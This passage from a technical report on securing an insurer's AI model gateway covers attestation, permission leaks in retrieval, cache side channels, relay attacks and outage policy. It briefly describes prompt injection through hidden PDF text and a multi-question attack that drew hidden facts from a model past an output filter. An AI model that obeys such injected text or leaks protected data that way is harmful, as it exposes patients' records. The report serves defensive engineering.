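All five let every legitimate task through. The full system's delay was 25.7%, or about 3 milliseconds, longer than with OAuth alone. Ordinary rules on tools, objects and order blocked most of the misuse without attestation. Attestation mattered more in a separate set of 190 attacks, some of which replaced or compromised the server. The full system blocked all 190, but 30 got through without attestation and the tie to a particular server.

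The gate's effectiveness depended heavily on its age limit for attestation results. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, it blocked every simulated attack that changed the server between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds it blocked none. These percentages depend on the delays built into the simulated attacks.

The main tests simulated the attestation, so they don't measure its real overhead. In the cloud measurements described earlier, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce one quote, so a fresh quote for every call would add far more than 3 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and describe the result as a feasible prototype.

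ACLE-MCP doesn't address prompt injection either. If hidden text in a PDF leads the host software to request a lease for claim 4472, the system will issue a valid lease for the wrong claim.

### Documents from someone else's files

Many applications search a document store and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search doesn't check the user's permissions, the model may receive documents the user isn't allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three remedies, using the example of a claims officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472.

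| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata filter | The store searches only passages whose labels match the officer's permissions | A change in permissions may require new labels on many passages |
| Separate collections | Each group has its own store | Storage and administration grow with the number of groups |
| Filter after the search | The application removes forbidden results before the model sees them | One faulty filter exposes everything the search returned |

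Unrestricted search can leak a great deal, though the amount depends on the data. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) assembled 100,000 prompts from a shared store without checking permissions, and 82% of them contained at least one forbidden item. None did when the system checked permissions before ranking the results. The check also improved the search, because forbidden items no longer took places among the top five. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a search of memory shared by several agents returned another agent's material in 43.9% of the 164 cases where it should have returned nothing.

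Filtering after the search can leak information even when it hides every forbidden row. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that a database that runs the full query before filtering may take longer when forbidden rows exist. An attacker who can send many queries can use those delays to work out what the rows contain.

Every label-based filter depends on documents having labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* also reports an experiment on 192 documents in which the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. When 12.5% of the labels were missing, the model copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. A system should apply the stricter rule to unlabelled documents, as with unlabelled prompts.

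Checking only the model's answer is no substitute. In the same experiment, a filter removed every passage copied from a protected document. An attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still got one model to reveal 48.3% of the hidden facts in its own words, compared with 3.3% after a single question.

### Answers from the cache

A gateway can save money by storing answers and reusing them. Suppose a senior handler asks for a summary of claim 4472 and the gateway stores the answer under the text of the question. If a junior handler without access to that claim asks the same question, the gateway returns the stored summary without querying the claims database, so the database's permission check never runs.

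A semantic cache is riskier still, because it also reuses answers for questions with a similar meaning. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) found that business questions that differed only in the time period often scored above 0.95 for similarity (1 means identical). Questions about claims 4471 and 4472 would probably also score high. Raising the similarity threshold for reusing an answer is not a reliable fix. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that, for any threshold below 1, the cache can give one customer an answer based on personal data that only another customer may access.

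The cache therefore has to check permissions as well as similarity. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes the simplest method, adding the user's identifier to the lookup so that nobody receives an answer produced for someone else. This reduces the savings, because two handlers with identical rights can no longer share an answer. The insurer could instead store a list of the documents behind each answer and have the policy engine check whether the new caller may read all of them. This would let colleagues share answers while blocking anyone who lost access to those documents after the gateway stored the answer.

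Providers keep a different kind of cache. When several prompts begin with the same long text, the provider can reuse its calculations for that text and charge less. Providers separate these caches by account, but a gateway company may send many of its own customers' requests through one account.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of accounts they controlled. The first account sent a long random text, and then the second sent the same text. If the provider reported cached tokens to the second account, it revealed that someone else had already sent the text. When the accounts shared one provider credential, all five open-source gateways tested leaked this information for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, it leaked for 12 of the 28 models tested.

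The leak lets an attacker confirm a guess but doesn't reveal the answer to a prompt. An attacker who knows how a document begins may still be able to guess the next part, check it and continue. On one live route, the researchers recovered eight successive pieces of a planted text this way. The pieces held only 16 bits of information in total, far less than a hospital report. A bigger risk for the insurer is again a fixed template in which only the diagnosis varies.

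Separate service accounts at the provider may not prevent this. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic's direct API separates them by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway company with more customers than that has to separate their caches itself, using a marker derived from each customer's authenticated identity. If it places the marker after the public instructions at the start of a prompt, customers can still share the cache for those instructions. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

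*Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that any saving a customer can observe from another customer's cached text reveals something about that text. Hiding the token count would not be enough, because the customer could still notice a lower price or a faster answer. To share the cache without this leak, the provider would have to keep the whole saving and delay its answers to hide the difference in speed.

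## Joining the controls on one request

A valid certificate, a genuine attestation quote, an unexpired token and a policy decision of "allow" can still refer to different machines or different requests, so the gateway has to check that they all refer to the same machine and the same request.

Suppose a claims handler asks the records model, which now runs on a rented confidential server, to summarise a hospital report. The handler also asks the provider's model to draft a letter confirming an appointment.

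### The two requests, check by check

| Check, in order | Medical record | Letter | What the result is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims service's certificate | Required | Required | This connection, through a signature over the handshake |
| Handler's login token | Required | Required | The handler and the gateway, but no particular connection |
| Attestation of the caller's server | Required | Required | The TPM that signed the quote |
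| Policy decision | Names the records model | Names the provider's model | Only the input that the gateway supplied |
| Model server's certificate | From the insurer's CA | From a public CA | This connection and a server name |
| Attestation of the model server | Processor and GPU | None | The server's TLS key, if the quote includes a hash of it |
| Gateway's own credential | Client certificate | Short-lived access token | The certificate to this connection, the token only to a service account |

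The login token, the caller's attestation and the policy decision have the weakest ties, and the claims service's certificate can strengthen all three. The login system can bind its token to that certificate through the `cnf` field, as RFC 8705 specifies for access tokens.

The attestation result has to name the machine to which SPIRE issued the certificate. The SPIFFE ID contains no machine name, so the insurer would have to give the verifier SPIRE's record of which agent requested which certificate.

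A policy engine usually returns only `true` or `false`, so the gateway should store each answer with the request number, the caller's certificate, the destination, the policy version and the time. It should use each answer for one attempt only, because each new destination needs its own decision. If the engine runs on another machine, the gateway also needs mTLS to that machine, or an intruder on the network could forge a `true` answer.

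### Evidence relayed from another machine

Suppose malware takes over the server that runs the claims service. When the verifier sends that server a fresh nonce, the malware forwards it to a healthy server elsewhere in the company, gets a quote from that server's TPM and returns the quote as its own. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct. Sasaki and colleagues list this relay attack separately from replay, because a nonce proves that evidence is new but not which machine produced it. On its own machines, the insurer can detect the relay by comparing the TPM's enrolment record with the machine that received the certificate.

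A relay at the model server is more serious because it can expose the prompt. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe an attacker who receives a prompt, reads it, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer. The handler would notice nothing. To do this, the attacker needs the credential that proves the service's name, if the client checks one, and either of these:

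- a running protected machine that passes the client's checks and lets the attacker read the prompt
- a copy of the private key that the genuine server's evidence vouches for

In six of the 14 designs that Gu and colleagues compare, the same key is used for the service's credential and for attestation, so an attacker who steals the credential also has the attested key. The insurer would have this problem if its CA certified the same key that appears in the quote. It is safer to keep the certified key separate and have the quote cover a value that is new for each connection.

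The TLSLatch system uses the fresh public key in the ServerHello message. A program inside the confidential VM observes the outgoing key and obtains an attestation quote containing the key's hash. The client computes the same hash from the ServerHello it received and sends a prompt only if the hashes match. The program attests only keys it has seen sent over a local connection. If it accepted keys from outside, an attacker could get the genuine server to attest the attacker's key.

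TLSLatch still fails if the attacker has the service's credential and has also compromised an approved machine, for example with a physical attack like TEE.fail. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique chip number. The verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence and rejects machines that the organisation doesn't own. The check took about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. For a rented server, however, the cloud company would have to issue the certificates, and its staff could still reach the hardware. The design also covers only processors, so the insurer would need a separate list of GPUs.

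### Formal analysis and the IETF's drafts

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols in which the server sends attestation evidence instead of an ordinary certificate. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another server running the same software. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, give the example of a server in a different data centre, which passes attestation because the measurement doesn't include the host name. Also requiring a certificate from the insurer's CA addresses this problem.

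It does not address relaying. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, described earlier, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) started from a model in which diversion was already fixed and still found an attack on all seven ways of tying a quote to a connection. They conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never be enough by itself to establish a firm tie to the keys that encrypt the application's data, here the prompts.

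The practical risk depends on what access the attacker starts with. The analysis assumes that the server's temporary private key can leak, for which it would take a physical attack, poor random numbers or a cloned virtual machine. It covers only connections in which the server authenticates and the client does not. The document is an individual draft by the people who found the flaw, and it argues for one side of a dispute. But the underlying paper passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, and Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding in the company's own product. An affected protocol draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the developer Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake.

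Gu and colleagues disagree with this group about what a tie must include. Sardar and Dubeyko argue in their draft that it must include a secret shared by client and server, whereas TLSLatch hashes a public value. Gu and colleagues offer a written proof that a public value is enough, provided that the program inside the VM attests only to local keys and the matching private key never leaks. Both sides therefore agree that a leaked key would defeat TLSLatch.

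An IETF working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, is chartered to develop a protocol that ties attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS itself, accompanied by formal analysis. According to the IETF's list, the only document the group had adopted as of September 2026 was a statement of goals and use cases. The July version, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), calls for evidence tied to both the connection and the machine's identifier, and for attestation to supplement certificates rather than replace them.

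Two competing protocols are still individual drafts, which means that the group has endorsed neither.

- Reddy (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, sends evidence during the handshake. The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 record that only 7 of the 26 people who answered had read the latest version.
- Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, send it after the handshake. Sardar is thus a leading critic of one approach and an author of the other.

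When attestation follows the handshake, the connection is usable for a moment before the evidence arrives. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection too early and says he can't see that part getting formal analysis.

The insurer controls both the gateway and the software in the confidential VM, so it doesn't have to wait for a standard. Both ends of a TLS connection can derive an extra value from the connection's secret keys. The model server can include that value in its quote, and the gateway can hold the prompt until it has checked the quote. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the gateway and the genuine server, each with a different value, so a relayed quote doesn't match the gateway's value. As with TLSLatch, the software in the VM must only quote values from its own connections. The insurer should have a specialist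 review this code, since the history of these protocols suggests that mistakes are easy to make and hard to see.

### Paths around the gateway

These checks do not protect a model that a program can reach without going through the gateway. The insurer needs both a network rule and a credential rule for each path, so that a mistake in one rule does not open the path.

| Path | Network rule | Credential rule |
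|---|---|---|
| A program connects directly to the records model | The model server accepts connections only from the gateway | The model server accepts only the gateway's name in a client certificate |
| Someone uses a monitoring or administration port on the model server | The port is closed or reachable only from a management machine | Administrators log in with their own certificates |
| A program calls the provider with its own key | Only the gateway may connect to the provider | The insurer deletes old keys and forbids new ones |
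| A program uses its cloud identity to call a hosted model | Only the gateway may connect to the cloud's model service | Only the gateway's role has permission to call models |
| An employee pastes a record into a personal account | Company machines block the provider's website | None, because the insurer doesn't control the account |

The network rules are compatible with zero trust because a machine on the permitted network still has to present a credential. For outbound traffic, the insurer should list the permitted destinations rather than the forbidden providers. Many services share network addresses, so the insurer will probably need an outbound proxy that filters by host name.

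*Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. Every outbound call fails unless a policy permits it, and the agent never holds a password or key. A separate program next to the agent fetches the credential, uses it for one operation and discards it, so a prompt injection that makes the agent print its settings reveals no key. The document is one company's individual draft, not a standard, but these two rules are sound without the rest of the design.

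The insurer should test the paths regularly. A scheduled job on the claims service's machine can try to connect directly to the records model and the provider and raise an alarm if either attempt succeeds.

### A latency budget

The table adds up published times for the medical record. The total is illustrative, because the times come from different systems and hardware that nobody has measured together. It assumes that 100 requests share each connection, 1,000 share each attestation of the model server, and 10 share each cached verdict.

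| Step | Measured by | Time | Share per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mTLS connections, 1 ms network delay | Rahul and colleagues | 50 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Tying evidence to the second connection | Gu and colleagues | 5.8 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Attesting the processor and GPU | Schambach and colleagues | 1,161 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Looking up verdicts on two servers | Nikou and colleagues | 66 ms | 6.6 ms |
| One OPA decision, 99th percentile | Cutler and colleagues | 1.9 ms | 1.9 ms |
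| Total | | About 1,285 ms | About 10 ms |

In Wang and Tian's live test, the first byte of an answer arrived after about 1.3 seconds, so ten milliseconds of checks would add less than 1% to the wait. Without any sharing between requests, the checks would nearly double the wait. The gateway should therefore attest a model server and open connections to it before sending it any prompts.

The request for the letter does not include attestation of the model server, but connecting to a distant provider takes longer. With 25 milliseconds of network delay, the connection accounts for about 2.2 of the roughly 8 milliseconds in total. The gateway also exchanges its identity token for an access token about once an hour.

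Running the model in confidential mode adds far more delay than checking it. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode lengthened the delay before the first token by 11.2% to 38.3%, with the smallest increase for the longest prompts. Even the smallest increase would add about 146 milliseconds to a 1.3-second delay.

Sharing connections also matters for capacity. When every request opened a new connection, TLSLatch levelled off at 270 to 290 requests a second, about a tenth of the rate without attestation. A batch mode reached 94% of that rate by checking many connections together, but confirmation came more than four seconds later on average. A short summary would be finished by then, so this mode is unsuitable for medical records.

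### When a service is down

| Service that fails | What the gateway still has | Medical record | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate issuer | Certificates with 30 to 60 minutes left | Continue until they expire | Continue until the provider token expires |
| Verifier | Recent verdicts | Refuse after a short limit | Refuse after a longer limit |
| Policy engine | Earlier decisions | Refuse | Reuse a recent decision if every input is the same |
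| Server that distributes policies | The last policy bundle | Refuse when the bundle is too old | Continue for longer |
| Provider's token endpoint | The current token | Unaffected | Send to the records model |

When SPIRE, the certificate issuer, goes down, letters can fail first. If SPIRE also signs the identity tokens for Anthropic, the gateway may have only about 90 seconds left on its access token, while its certificates last at least half an hour. The records model can write the letters during the outage, but the provider's model must not take over records work, since a record may never go to the provider.

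How long a cached verdict remains safe depends on how many records the insurer is prepared to expose if the server has just been compromised:

`records at risk = records per second × (age of evidence + cache time + time to act)`

At ten records a second, 130 records are at risk if the evidence is two seconds old, the cache lasts ten seconds and closing the connections takes one second. If the verifier fails and an administrator extends the cache to five minutes, the number rises to 3,030. The insurer should therefore choose the limit before an outage, while nobody is under pressure to restore service.

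Under the passport model, the gateway can keep using a signed attestation result while the verifier is down, but it should not extend the result's expiry time. A cached policy decision depends on more inputs than an attestation result does, so the gateway may reuse one only for the same caller, handler, action, destination and policy version. It must still check the budget each time.

For medical records, the gateway should fail closed, meaning that it refuses requests it cannot check, because the insurer can recover from an outage but cannot take back a record that has reached the wrong company. If a handler needs a summary to approve urgent treatment, a refusal could harm the patient by delaying that treatment, so the insurer also needs a manual procedure in which someone reads the original report.

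Failing open is easier to justify for letters, since most contain little sensitive information and a stalled claims department is expensive. But a handler may have pasted a diagnosis into one, and if the gateway fails open, an attacker who can cause an outage could switch off the checks. A reasonable compromise is to accept older verdicts and decisions for letters, perhaps for 15 minutes, but never to drop authentication or accept an expired certificate. The insurer's emergency route should be a second gateway with the same rules, like the one LinkedIn's engineers recommend.

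### Withdrawing access during an answer

The insurer may withdraw someone's access while a model is still streaming its answer. TLS does not repeat its checks on an open connection, and TLSLatch likewise applies its original decision to every later request on that connection.

Whether to cut the stream depends on the reason for the withdrawal.

| Reason | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|
| The handler changes departments | Let the current answer finish and refuse the next request |
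| Someone has stolen the claims service's key | Cut every stream to that certificate at once |
| The model server fails attestation | Cut the stream, discard the answer and stop sending prompts there |
| The insurer withdraws an agent's permission | Cut the stream and block any tool call that has not started |

Cutting the stream keeps the rest of the answer from a thief and prevents a handler from relying on text from a compromised server. It cannot recover the prompt, which the model server already has. The claims service must treat an answer without its normal ending as incomplete, because a summary that stops before the diagnosis could look finished.

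To cut off the right answers, the gateway needs a list of those still streaming, indexed by certificate, handler, agent and model server. In Wang and Tian's test, a whole answer took about 3.3 seconds. If the gateway downloads new rules only once a minute, most answers will end before a withdrawal arrives, so urgent withdrawals need a separate channel that delivers them immediately. Sharif proposes a signed feed for this, which can withdraw a model from every agent or an agent from every model. The feed numbers its messages so that an attacker can't replay an old one.

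Agents may keep one connection open for hours, so a check at the start covers much less of their work. Mihalcea's document describes an agent that must present fresh evidence over the existing connection before making a payment or taking another high-impact action.

### What a small team can run

Two or three engineers with other duties can run controls that rarely change and fail in obvious ways. Some other controls need a platform group that maintains shared infrastructure and answers alarms at night. The controls below are ordered by how much they reduce risk for the work they take, starting with the highest.

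| Order | Control | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block direct routes to models and delete stray provider keys | Small team |
| 2 | Replace the gateway's provider key with short-lived tokens | Small team, if its cloud platform already issues identity tokens |
| 3 | mTLS between the claims service, gateway and records model | Small team for three programs, platform group for hundreds |
| 4 | A short policy with tests and a default of deny | Small team |
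| 5 | Automatic certificates from SPIRE | Platform group |
| 6 | TPM attestation of model servers | Platform group |
| 7 | Confidential GPU servers with the insurer's own verifier | Platform group |
| 8 | Evidence tied to each connection | Platform group with specialist help |

SPIRE belongs with the platform group because an outage can stop every program within the hour. TPM attestation belongs there too, because every update requires new reference values. An insurer without a platform group can start attestation in alarm-only mode and begin refusing requests once false alarms are rare.

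If the insurer rents its model server from the start, the cloud company's administrators are already a risk, so the confidential server should instead come before SPIRE. A small team could pay a specialist company to run the verifier, but that company would then decide which servers receive medical records.
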